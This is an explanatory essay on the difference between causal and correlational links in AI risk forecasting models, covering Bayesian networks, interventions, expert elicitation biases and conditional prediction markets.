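# Causal and correlational links in forecasting models of AI risk

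## What does an arrow between two risk variables claim?

A forecast of AI risk is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some serious harm, such as a wave of cyberattacks or a catastrophe that kills a large part of the world's population. To make this estimate, forecasters usually build a risk model. They break the question into uncertain quantities or events, called *risk variables*, and specify how these are related. Examples of risk variables are the pace of AI progress, the intensity of competition between AI companies, the strictness of regulation, and whether a catastrophe happens by 2100.

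Many forecasting models of AI risk include diagrams with arrows between variables. A causal arrow from one variable to another means that if someone intervened to change the first, the second would change too. This is a stronger claim than that the two are correlated, and much of the evidence available to forecasters shows only correlation.

A variable needs a stated range of values before anyone can assign it a probability. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of AI experts and experienced forecasters from May and June 2026, defines a catastrophe as an AI-related event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In its "slow" scenario for 2030, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in its "rapid" scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put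 the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

### Dependence and the scenario-weighted forecast

Both figures are *conditional probabilities*. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability that A and B both happen divided by the probability that A happens. In other words, it is the share of possible futures with A that also contain B. A conditional forecast gives one such probability for each value of the condition. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of the UN climate panel's temperature projections, one for each air pollution scenario.

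Two variables are *dependent* when learning the value of one changes the probability of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines A and B as independent if P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B), and as dependent, or correlated, if it does not. Correlation in this sense does not require a data series or a linear relationship, so the term can apply to models of AI risk even though nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to count and the models' probabilities are mostly expert judgements.

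In an invented example used throughout, R stands for rapid AI progress and C for catastrophe. Rapid progress has a probability of 20%. Catastrophe has a probability of 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is not. The 10% and 2% are based on the survey's medians, with everything short of "rapid" grouped together, while the 20% is just a round number. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 200 have rapid progress, and 20 of those end in catastrophe. The other 800 do not have rapid progress, and 16 of those end in catastrophe. The overall probability of catastrophe is therefore 36 in 1,000, or 3.6%.

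This is a *scenario-weighted forecast*. The forecaster divides the future into scenarios that exclude one another and together leave nothing out, gives each a weight, which is its probability, and adds up the risk in each scenario multiplied by its weight:

P(C) = P(R) × P(C | R) + P(not R) × P(C | not R) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

With more scenarios, the sum just has more terms. The weights must be probabilities, but published figures that look like weights aren't always probabilities. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel became known for a figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, the institute reworded its report after readers objected. The 23% is the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to pick "rapid" as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. An expert who felt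 sure of a borderline outcome could also answer 23%, because they would expect the panel to split.

R and C are clearly dependent. If they were independent, rapid progress and catastrophe would coincide in about 7 futures out of 1,000, but they coincide in 20. Dependence has no direction. Learning that progress is rapid raises the chance of catastrophe from 3.6% to 10%, and learning that a catastrophe happened raises the chance that progress was rapid from 20% to 56% (20 futures out of 36). Whether slowing progress would lower the risk at all depends on why R and C are dependent, which cannot be determined from these numbers alone. So although the rapid fifth of the futures holds more than half of the catastrophes, it does not follow that a government able to prevent rapid progress would cut the risk to 2%.

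### Four ways to get a dependence

In a book published posthumously in 1956, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that when two events are correlated, either one causes the other or something earlier causes both. People who work from recorded cases have to add another possibility, that the correlation comes from how the cases came to be recorded.

Modellers most naturally read an arrow as a claim that the first variable influences the second. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, give the example of a variable for how autonomously an AI model can work and another for how far attacks can scale. When AI does more of the work, attackers need fewer people and can run more attacks. The paper cites an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic investigated in 2025, in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations.

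The influence can also run against the order in which a modeller happens to list the variables. Suppose that countries with strict AI rules turn out to have had more AI accidents. Rules might conceivably cause accidents, but it is likelier that accidents bring on rules. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected just this, namely that warning events would trigger protective mandates before any catastrophe reached the 10% threshold. (If the mandates then prevent accidents, the influence runs both ways.)

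A *common cause* is a third variable that influences both of the others. Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights. Neither infects the other, but they eat at the same restaurants, where the food is sometimes tainted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through the example with numbers. On one night in ten the food is tainted, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill; on other nights each has a 10% chance. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were unrelated. Once we know whether the food was tainted, the man's illness gives no further information about the lady's. In Reichenbach's terms, the common cause *screens off* one effect from the other.

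Many pairs of variables in AI risk models may have a common cause. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that a model with valuable capabilities for writing malware probably also has them for evading detection. Plausibly, the same general advance produced both skills. For R and C, an obvious possible common cause is competition. Companies in a race might spend more on computing power, which speeds progress, and less on safety testing, which raises the risk at any pace of progress.

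Selection is the least intuitive source of dependence, because it can produce a dependence between unrelated variables. It arises when two independent variables both influence a third and the analyst looks only at cases where the third has a particular value. This is a natural concern with incident databases, and participants in the workshop raised selection effects among the biases of such records. Suppose that, of 1,000 AI incidents, 100 are severe and 200 involve a famous developer, with no connection between the two, so that 20 are both. Journalists write up an incident only if it is severe or the developer is famous, and a database collects what they write. Of its 280 entries, 200 are about famous developers, and 10% of those are severe. The other 80 are all severe, because journalists would not have covered them otherwise. An analyst who assumed the database was representative of all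 incidents would wrongly conclude that famous developers make far safer systems, entirely because of how journalists chose what to cover.

Reichenbach's principle has exceptions, and two of them occur in risk models. The first is that variables can overlap by definition. The institute's survey asked about a catastrophe caused by AI and also about a catastrophe from any cause. If the first happens, the second has happened too, though neither influences the other. The second exception is that variables can share a trend. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with high values of one tend to have high values of the other. The philosopher Elliott Sober used this example to show how little such a correlation can mean. According to the encyclopedia, readings from successive years are not independent draws, so the correlation in the sample is no evidence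 of a dependence in the underlying probabilities. Nearly everything about AI has been rising, so a modeller who compares any two of these rising series will find a correlation.

### What the arrow adds

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables and arrows in which no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. It also includes a table for each variable, giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. With one arrow from R to C, the tables hold the three numbers already given: 20% for R, and 10% or 2% for C, depending on R. Multiplying the matching probabilities from the tables gives the probability of every combination of values, so the network compactly stores all the dependences in the model.

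That description doesn't mention causes, and writers on AI risk switch between a probabilistic and a causal reading of it. Jackson and Raman's paper on cyber threats introduces the arrows as "probabilistic interactions and influences" and some pages later says the network encodes causal relationships. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on turning AI risk arguments into formal models, calls them "direct dependencies" in its definition and then describes them as causal beliefs about how the world works. A network that only stores probabilities has to get those probabilities right, which more than one arrangement of arrows can do. If the arrows are causal, the network also has to be right about what would happen if someone intervened.

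In the causal reading given by the encyclopedia's entry on causal models, an arrow from X to Y means that there is at least one way of fixing all the other variables in the model so that setting X to a different value changes Y. X may still have no effect on Y most of the time. In the entry's example of a gas grill, the gas level affects the flame only if somebody presses the igniter. The arrow doesn't show the size or sign of the effect, which have to come from the tables. Whether an arrow belongs in the model also depends on which other variables are included. A modeller may draw an arrow from the pace of progress to catastrophe because fast progress leaves little time for testing. If testing time is then added as a separate variable, the direct arrow may have to be removed.

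Leaving out an arrow is also a claim. Read causally, a diagram with only R, C and a single arrow between them implies that R and C have no common cause. The entry uses a double-headed arrow for a common cause that a modeller suspects but cannot name.

### Observing and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two questions. P(C | R) is the probability of catastrophe given that one *observes* rapid progress, and P(C | do(R)) is the probability of catastrophe if somebody *makes* progress rapid. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for the smallest case in which such quantities differ, where two variables both copy a third. Seeing that one copy is on reveals that the other is on too, but switching one on by hand does not affect the other.

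The encyclopedia has a version with less extreme numbers. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana and tends to give her a migraine, each with a 90% chance on deficient days and 10% on others. Bananas do not cause migraines. She eats a banana on 26% of days and is deficient on 69% of those, so her chance of a migraine is about 65% on banana days and about 12% on other days. If she instead decides whether to eat a banana by an outside rule that doesn't depend on her potassium level, the chance of deficiency is 20% either way. The chance of a migraine is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, with or without the banana.

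In the diagram, the intervention removes every arrow that points *into* the banana variable and keeps the others. In the tables, it gives the banana's chosen value a probability of 1 and leaves the other variables' tables unchanged. Observing the banana keeps all the arrows, so the observation can change our estimate of the potassium and, through it, our estimate of the migraine.

In a simulation, one can estimate both quantities by counting. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused eight runs of a strategy game at turn 60 and replayed each from there a thousand times with different random numbers. To find P(Y | X), they took the replays in which X occurred and counted how many contained Y. For interventions, they replayed a simulated epidemic from the same day with and without a vaccination campaign. Outside a simulation there is only one timeline, so, as they note,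 we can never observe both the result of an intervention and what would have happened otherwise.

In the example, P(C | R) = 10% is calculated from the 200 futures in which progress turned out to be rapid, for whatever reason. To find P(C | do(R)), one would have to impose rapid progress on all 1,000 futures, including the 800 in which progress would have been slower, and run them again. The policy question about slowing down concerns P(C | do(not R)), which could be 2%, 3.6%, or some other number, depending on which of the sources of dependence is present.

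It is unclear what "do" refers to when the variable is as broad as the pace of AI progress. In the theory, an intervention overrides the usual causes of one variable and leaves the processes governing the others unchanged. Hardly any real policy does this. Under a limit on chip exports, progress would still respond to money and talent, so the limit is what the encyclopedia calls a *soft* intervention, one that influences a variable without removing the arrows into it. The limit might also intensify competition between countries, which would mean it acts on a second variable too.

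A modeller can abuse the freedom to decide which actions count as interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes a modeller, Sofia, who waits for the results and counts an action as the intervention she had in mind only if they match her prediction. The paper proves that if interventions are defined this loosely, every causal network that fits the observed probabilities also counts as correct about interventions, whichever way its arrows point. Someone could likewise draw an arrow from progress to catastrophe and then, when a slowdown fails to lower the risk, decide that it was the wrong kind of slowdown. To claim anything with the arrow, the modeller has to say beforehand which actions would count as interventions.

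## Does the direction of an arrow matter if one only wants a probability?

The direction of an arrow doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how likely a catastrophe is, and not how a policy would change that likelihood, as long as they trust their numbers and expect the world to keep behaving as it did when they collected them. Diagrams with different arrows can store exactly the same probabilities, in which case they give the same overall probability of catastrophe.

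### One distribution, several diagrams

The probability that R and C both happen is P(R) × P(C | R), which also equals P(C) × P(R | C). A modeller can therefore start from either variable. In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) call two diagrams equivalent if filling in their tables can produce the same set of distributions. This is usually called *Markov equivalence*.

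With an arrow from R to C, the tables in the running example hold 20%, 10% and 2%. Reversing the arrow means sorting the same 1,000 futures by catastrophe first. A catastrophe occurs in 36 of them (3.6%). Rapid progress occurs in 20 of those 36 (55.6%) and in 180 of the other 964 (18.7%). These three percentages fill the new tables, which describe the same futures as the old ones.

The reversed arrow makes no sense as a causal claim if R is about progress up to 2030 and C is about what happens afterwards. But the arithmetic doesn't reflect the dates, so the modeller has to take them into account.

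The numbers also fit a diagram with no arrow between R and C. Let L stand for an intense race between AI companies, which has a probability of 26%. Rapid progress has a probability of 69.2% with a race and 2.7% without one. Catastrophe has a probability of 11% with a race and 1% without one, whatever the pace of progress. Of the 260 futures with a race, 180 have rapid progress, and 11% of those, or 19.8, end in catastrophe. Of the 740 without a race, 20 have rapid progress, and 1% of those, or 0.2, end in catastrophe. The total is 20 futures with both rapid progress and catastrophe, as before.

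| Diagram | Probabilities in the tables | P(C) | P(C) if a policy prevents rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| R → C | P(R) = 20%; P(C \| R) = 10%; P(C \| not R) = 2% | 3.6% | 2% |
| C → R | P(C) = 3.6%; P(R \| C) = 55.6%; P(R \| not C) = 18.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| R ← L → C | P(L) = 26%; P(R \| L) = 69.2%; P(R \| not L) = 2.7%; P(C \| L) = 11%; P(C \| not L) = 1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The last column differs because an intervention on R removes the arrows into R and leaves everything else alone. If the race is what causes catastrophes, a policy that only holds back progress leaves 260 futures with a race in them, each as dangerous as before. (If there is both a race and a direct arrow from R to C, the answer would normally lie between 2% and 3.6%.)

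Strictly speaking, only R → C and C → R are Markov equivalent. *Equivalent Causal Models* (2020) points out that the term does not apply to models with different variables, and the common-cause diagram has an extra variable, L. It matches the others only on R and C, when L is ignored. It also has five numbers to choose and only three to match, so other values would fit equally well. For instance, the race could have a probability of 30%, with rapid progress in two thirds of the futures with a race and none of the others, and a catastrophe risk of 10% with a race and about 0.9% without.

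Collecting data on the race too helps less than one might expect. Suppose that rapid progress sets off the race, which then causes the catastrophes (R → L → C). The race has a probability of 90% if progress is rapid and 10% if it is not, and the 11% and 1% stay the same. Every combination of R, L and C then has the same probability as in the common-cause diagram, but preventing rapid progress now cuts the risk to 2%.

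Data can still exclude some diagrams. Verma and Pearl show that two diagrams over the same variables are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs and have arrows from two unlinked variables meeting at a third in the same places. In R → L ← C, the arrows from progress (R) and catastrophe (C) meet at the race (L), which makes R and C independent, but in the example they are not. Where the data seem to require an arrow that runs backwards in time, the paper suggests an unknown common cause as one possible explanation.

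In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues favour running several risk models with different structures, and they treat similar estimates as a reason for more confidence. That is sensible if the models draw on different evidence. But if modellers fill in R → C and R ← L → C from the same survey, both models will give 3.6% whether or not either diagram is right. They also suggest using separate models for separate questions, such as whether a risk has crossed a threshold and which mitigation would work best. Any diagram in the table can be used to check whether the risk is above 3%, but someone needs to justify its arrows before it is used to choose a mitigation.

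### When conditions change

Even a forecaster who advises no one has to worry about causes if the future will differ from the conditions behind the numbers. Suppose researchers discover a cheap training method that makes rapid progress 40% likely, with or without a race. A forecaster who believes in the arrow from R to C changes the scenario weights and keeps the conditional probabilities:

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%

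This is wrong if the race is a common cause. The race is no more likely than before, so the risk of catastrophe is still 3.6%. P(C | R) was as high as 10% because nine in ten of the futures with rapid progress also had a race. Now only 26% of them do, so P(C | R) falls to 3.6%.

Rapid progress might instead have become 40% likely because a race became more likely. For that, the probability of a race would have to rise from 26% to about 56%, and the risk of catastrophe would rise to 6.6%. So the same news, that rapid progress is now twice as likely, can justify a forecast of 3.6%, 5.2% or 6.6%, and no policy is involved in any of these cases. (A projection of AI capability from computing power faces the same problem if the two have only grown side by side.)

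Conditions in AI change often. Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots that set a likely attack pathway against an assumed state of the defences. But defenders adapt and attackers change tactics, sometimes within a single attack and certainly from month to month. Modellers can add these responses to the diagram, which requires estimating many more numbers, or keep a static model and replace it often. Workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

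### Replacing one number

In a causal diagram, each table is supposed to describe one mechanism, the process that determines a variable's value. If a mechanism changes, the modeller replaces its table and keeps the rest. This property, *modularity*, is also why an intervention on R leaves the other tables unchanged.

Suppose R → C is the true diagram and better safety testing halves the risk under rapid progress, from 10% to 5%. The modeller changes that one number, and the forecast becomes 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.6%. With the arrow reversed, the modeller has to change all three numbers: P(C) from 3.6% to 2.6%, P(R | C) from 55.6% to 38.5%, and P(R | not C) from 18.7% to 19.5%. A modeller who changed only P(C) would get the right overall risk, but the model would imply a risk of 7.4% instead of 5% under rapid progress, and 1.4% instead of 2% under slower progress, where the better testing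 had no effect.

The thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists modular construction as an advantage of Bayesian networks for AI risk. Modellers can check each part of an argument before assembling the whole, and specialists can contribute what they know without understanding the rest. But this works only if the arrows follow the causal mechanisms. An expert on safety testing can help estimate P(C | R), but no specialist has expertise in P(R | not C).

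The same goes for reusing parts of one model in another, which the workshop report discusses as a way to save effort. Cybersecurity models can build on MITRE ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of attackers' steps, but the report finds no equivalent for loss of control over AI. A new model could reuse a table of how attackers respond to better defences, but probably not one of how attacks and defences happened to vary together in one period.

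### Asking experts for the numbers

AI risk models depend heavily on expert judgement, so the direction of an arrow also determines which questions the experts have to answer. For R → C, they estimate how likely a catastrophe is if progress is rapid. For C → R, they estimate how likely it is that progress was rapid, given that a catastrophe has happened. If experts were perfectly consistent, the modeller could calculate the answers to either set of questions from the answers to the other, but real people are less consistent than that.

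In *Causal Schemata in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, an early version of their 1980 chapter on causal schemas, Tversky and Kahneman (1977) asked people whether it is more probable that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. Blue eyes are about equally common in both generations, so the two probabilities are equal. Only 35 people said so, while 106 chose the inference from mother to daughter and 34 chose the reverse. When asked whether one can better predict a son's height from his father's or a father's from his son's, 111 people preferred to predict the son's height, 15 preferred to predict the father's, and 24 had no preference. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people give evidence more weight when they see it as a cause than when they see it as an equally informative effect.

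Another of their problems came from a 1972 discussion of *cross-impact* forecasting, in which experts judge how each event in a set would alter the chances of the others. Students were asked whether the US Congress is more likely to pass a law against mercury pollution within five years if mercury kills more than 500 people in that time. They were also asked whether more than 500 deaths are more or less likely if Congress passes the law. Of 68 students, 58 said that the deaths make the law more likely and the law makes the deaths less likely. These answers contradict each other, though each sounds reasonable. If the law is more probable given the deaths, the two coincide more often than independent events would, so the deaths must also be more probable given the law. The students were thinking of deaths before the law in one answer and deaths after it in the other.

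A survey about AI accidents and AI regulation by 2030 would encourage the same mistake. Giving the two events separate dates would remove the contradiction but not the underlying habit. In another problem, with clear dates, 83 people judged whether a marked rise in solar heating during the 1980s would make fuel rationing in the 1990s more or less likely. Of these, 68 said less likely, presumably because solar heating saves fuel. Tversky and Kahneman thought the opposite more plausible, because a rush to solar heating would be a sign that fuel was already scarce. They granted that no formal argument could settle the question. Likewise, an expert who hears "if governments adopt strict AI rules" may think about what the rules would prevent and forget what must have happened to make governments adopt them.

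Causal stories affected probability judgements in later experiments, but not always in the same direction. Bes, Sloman and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian Inference*, gave 144 students the same statistics with different explanations. In one scenario, muscle tone, magnesium level and sleep quality were all high in 40% of people, all low in 40%, and mixed in the rest. The students then estimated, for example, how likely a woman who sleeps well is to have good muscle tone. On average, estimates were highest when the explanation made the known fact a cause of the other, lower when it made it an effect, and lowest when it gave both a common cause. If experts on AI risk behave similarly, a modeller who presents R and C as joint results of a race will get a lower P(C | R) from the same evidence than one who presents an arrow between them.

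Fernbach and Darlow (2009), in *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, found the opposite error. They asked 180 people about pairs of causes and effects, such as drug addiction in a mother and in her newborn baby, and compared the answers with what participants' own estimates of the component probabilities implied. Judgements from effect to cause were about right. Judgements from cause to effect were too low, averaging 72 out of 100 when the components implied 81, because people overlooked other possible causes of the effect. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Tversky and Kahneman had people compare both directions side by side, while each of Fernbach and Darlow's participants saw only one direction for a given pair. Still, Bes and colleagues report that a follow-up by Fernbach's group failed to replicate Tversky and Kahneman's specific effect.

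In the running example, forgetting other causes would lower the forecast only slightly, from 3.6% to 3.2%. If rapid progress adds its own risk independently of the 2% that exists anyway, it has to cause a catastrophe in 8.2% of cases for the total to reach 10%. An expert who thinks only of catastrophes caused by rapid progress will answer 8.2% instead of 10%. The error can be much worse when the condition is minor. *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* describes an experiment on the 2010 US congressional elections in which people who learned that a newspaper had endorsed a single Republican candidate were *less* willing to bet on a Republican majority than people who had heard nothing.

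Expertise does not seem to prevent this neglect. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports it among medical professionals judging cases of psychopathology. In the experiments in *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, telling people whether the other causes were present or absent did help. A survey on AI risk could do this by asking separately about rapid progress with a race and without one.

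*On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* (Burns and Pearl, 1980) is the most direct test of whether to ask for probabilities from cause to effect or from effect to cause. In the study, 107 undergraduates answered questions about themselves, such as whether they took typing lessons at school and whether they now type fast. Then 58 graduate students, whose pay depended on accuracy, estimated the proportions. For each of twelve cause-effect pairs, a graduate student estimated either how common the cause was and how common the effect was with and without it, or the same three numbers with cause and effect swapped. Burns and Pearl expected the causal direction to give more accurate estimates. Over all the conditional probabilities, they found nine significant differences in accuracy, six in favour of the causal direction and three against, and concluded that neither direction was generally better.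 This result may not carry over to AI catastrophes, because the graduate students had plenty of experience with the everyday facts they were asked about, and nobody has experience of AI catastrophes.

A modeller can at least ask for the conditional probabilities in both directions and check whether they agree. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance of rapid progress, a 10% chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid, and a 2% chance if it isn't. These figures imply that, if a catastrophe happens, there is a 56% chance that progress was rapid. If the expert instead says 90%, and stands by that figure and by the 20% and 10%, the risk without rapid progress has to be under 0.3%, and the overall forecast of catastrophe drops from 3.6% to 2.2%.

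## Why is the gap between two conditional forecasts not an effect?

Forecasters often publish conditional probabilities in pairs, one if an event happens and one if it doesn't. Readers naturally take the difference as the event's effect. *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026), a blog post by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, shows how badly this can mislead. In the post, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, estimated the probability that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage at about 62% if the US legislated a pause on frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it did not. A reader who took the difference as an effect would conclude that a pause makes such a disaster roughly eight times more likely.

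Opus 5's explanation was quite different. It gave a pause only a 1.5% chance and argued that the current government would reverse its position within weeks only after a shock. If there is a pause, then, something has very probably already gone wrong, and the shock is a common cause of the pause and the damage. FutureSearch considers the forecast well reasoned and thinks the problem lies in the question.

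The same two figures could also arise if a pause makes AI safer. Suppose that, out of 1,000 possible futures, 30 contain a shock, and Congress passes a pause in 15 of those and in none of the others. After a shock, the chance of billion-dollar damage is 70% without a pause and 62% with one. Without a shock, the chance is 7%. Damage then occurs in about 9 of the 15 futures with a pause (62%) and in about 78 of the 985 without one (8%). These percentages match Opus 5's, even though the pause lowers the risk in every future where Congress adopts it.

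The shock might also be the damage itself. If an AI accident causes more than a billion dollars in damage and Congress responds with a pause, the outcome causes the condition. The question, as FutureSearch reports it, sets a deadline for the pause but no start date for the damage, so damage that came before the pause would also count.

None of this makes 62% a bad forecast. An insurer who hears that Congress has passed a pause should become much more worried about AI damage. A senator deciding how to vote should not conclude that voting yes causes it. (The gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's 10% and 2% needs the same caution.)

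### Bets have the same problem

Betting for money doesn't remove the ambiguity. In a conditional prediction market, people bet on an outcome and get their money back if a stated condition fails. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight discusses one about the war in Ukraine, in which people bet internet points instead of money. Traders put the chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone. Dynomight used related markets to calculate an implied chance of 5.4% if NATO did not.

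The obvious explanation is that NATO and Russian planes would clash and the conflict would escalate. Dynomight thinks this is probably right but points out another possibility. Nobody knows exactly how aggressive NATO's leaders are, and declaring a no-fly zone would show traders that they are aggressive. Aggressive leaders might also send tanks, so the prices could be the same even if the no-fly zone itself had no effect on the risk.

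Reverse causation can also produce a gap. Suppose traders expect higher carbon emissions if countries sign a climate treaty than if they don't. The treaty may increase emissions. Or it may have no effect on them, and voters may demand it only after emissions have risen and the climate has become frightening.

In Dynomight's example of selection, a blogger lets people bet on whether he would reinstate a banned commenter after reading their appeal. The bets are cancelled if he doesn't read it. If an assistant forwards only appeals with at least an 80% chance of success, traders have reason to price even a terrible appeal at 80% or more, because their bets count only if the assistant has found it convincing.

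These are all possibilities, but *Partisan Impacts on the Economy* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) measures the size of the error in a real case. On the afternoon of the 2004 US presidential election, flawed exit polls predicted that George W. Bush would lose. His chance of winning on a prediction market fell from about 55% to 30%, and stocks fell by nearly 1%. As the votes came in, his chance rose to 95% and stocks gained 1.5%. Mistakes in exit polls don't depend on the state of the economy, so these movements give a fairly clean estimate of the effect traders expected a Bush presidency to have. By this estimate, they expected share prices to be 1.5 to 2% higher under Bush than under his opponent, John Kerry.

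A similar analysis of the 17 months before the election gave an apparent effect on stocks about ten times as large, because a strong economy had been helping both share prices and Bush. For oil, the earlier data gave the wrong sign. Election-night data showed that traders expected higher oil prices under Bush, but in the earlier data his chances rose when oil prices fell, probably because cheap oil helped his campaign. The study compares price movements rather than pairs of conditional forecasts, but treating the gap between two conditional forecasts as an effect is the same mistake of reading a correlation as a cause.

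### The dispute over decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments and companies use conditional markets to make decisions, an idea he calls *futarchy*. They would run one market for each option and choose the option with the best predicted outcome. Critics have objected since at least 2015, when *Prediction Markets are Confounded* argued that these markets estimate non-causal probabilities and could lead a society to the wrong decision.

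In 2025 Dynomight illustrated the objection with two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is rigged to land the same way on every flip, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. People bet on each coin landing heads. A day before the markets close, the organiser reveals which way coin B always lands. When the markets close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

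At the start, someone who wants heads should choose coin A, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If coin B is the heads kind, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and the trader will get $1. If it is the tails kind, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. The trader either profits or breaks even, so coin B is worth buying at any price below $1.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction market site Manifold, set up this market. Coin B quickly rose to 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Another user added derivative markets in the hope of correcting the price, but it stayed far above coin A's. (A price of 90 cents makes sense if traders expect the organiser to end up flipping the wrong coin about one time in seven.)

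Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the price was badly biased and that basing a decision on it would be a mistake. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then someone uses that information to decide. He calls the result *decision selection bias* and says it is avoidable. By the time Bailey's market closed, everyone knew what coin B was, and the prices were right.

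Dynomight's other version is harder to dismiss. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the markets close immediately and the organiser chooses which coin to flip. If it is 2, the organiser reveals what coin B is. The decision and the information are equally likely to come first. A trader betting their own money would then value coin B at about 74 cents, so if the decision comes first, the organiser flips the worse coin. Even if coin B had only a 50% chance of heads, it would be worth 67 cents, still more than coin A. Hanson accepts that this price is biased too. He proposes holding a new market just before each moment when a decision is possible, with three options of coin A, coin B, or waiting.

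Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives the general rule that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. Suppose a company's board knows exactly what the shares would be worth with and without the current chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. The board fires the chief executive only when that is better for the shares, so the "fired" price and the "kept" price are averages over different sets of possibilities. In Hanson's example, the "kept" price is higher even though, given only what the traders know, firing the chief executive would be better for the shares. He designed the example as a worst case and finds that such reversals are rare when he varies the correlation between the shares' values with and without the chief executive. To avoid them, he recommends letting insiders trade, announcing the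 time of the decision, or letting the market decide directly.

The rule follows from the causal structure. If forecasters already know everything that influences the decision and also bears on the outcome, they learn nothing more about the world from the decision, so P(outcome | decision) equals P(outcome | do(decision)). Opus 5's forecast is very far from meeting this condition, because Congress would be responding to a shock that had not happened when the model made its forecast.

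Manifold's newsletter calls the coin market artificial. Real policies don't have exactly known odds, for example, and nobody normally promises to reveal the truth shortly before a decision. It compares the problem to gerrymandering, a real fault of elections but not a reason to give up on them. The comparison is fair for a board that can hold a market on the morning of its decision. It is less reassuring for AI policy, where forecasters often make conditional forecasts months or years before anybody acts, and plenty of information arrives in between.

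People also disagree about whether putting the market in charge would be enough. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. The bull would do slightly more harm than good. But each trader has only partial information about the economy, and may reason that the others will approve such a waste only if they have seen signs of a strong economy. The price of the "approve" contract then rises, and the proposal passes. Conversely, the market could reject a stimulus package because approval would suggest that a crisis is coming.

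This argument depends on traders sharing a belief about what approval means. The post says the belief is arbitrary, and that the bias shrinks when everyone is well informed about the economy. The argument also has little real-world evidence. Ford once ran conditional markets on whether customers would like proposed car features if the company tested them, and the low and middling prices turned out to be far too high. Traders may have reasoned that Ford would test only promising features, but Ford may also have cancelled some of the bets instead of settling them, which makes the prices hard to interpret.

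### Ways to ask for an effect

The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. A random choice has no causes in common with the outcome, so the conditional probability is also the interventional one. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip determines the decision. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker can use the prices as advice. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes randomising only 0.1% of the time. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for.) Few traders would study a question that almost never pays out, so the post recommends raising the subsidy a thousandfold. If the organiser pays a $10 million subsidy one time in a thousand, the average cost is $10,000.

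Refunding bets when the decision isn't random is essential. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* calculates that if those bets stand, making 5% of decisions at random weakens the link between the decision and hidden conditions by only 5%. Hanson prefers to randomly reject 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise adopt, because skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He acknowledges that this gives a good estimate only for rejection, and the estimate for adoption may still be biased.

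Refunds also make manipulation cheaper. Suppose that officials choose at random between two contractors 1% of the time, and otherwise choose the one with the higher price 80% of the time. A contractor who bids up its own price wins the contract because of that price in 79% of cases. It risks its stake only when it is chosen at random, which happens in 0.5% of cases, so it could stake nearly 160 times the value of the contract and still break even. Defenders reply that the larger subsidies would attract other traders to bet against the manipulator. In any case, randomising requires the decision-maker's consent, and Congress is not going to decide on an AI pause at random.

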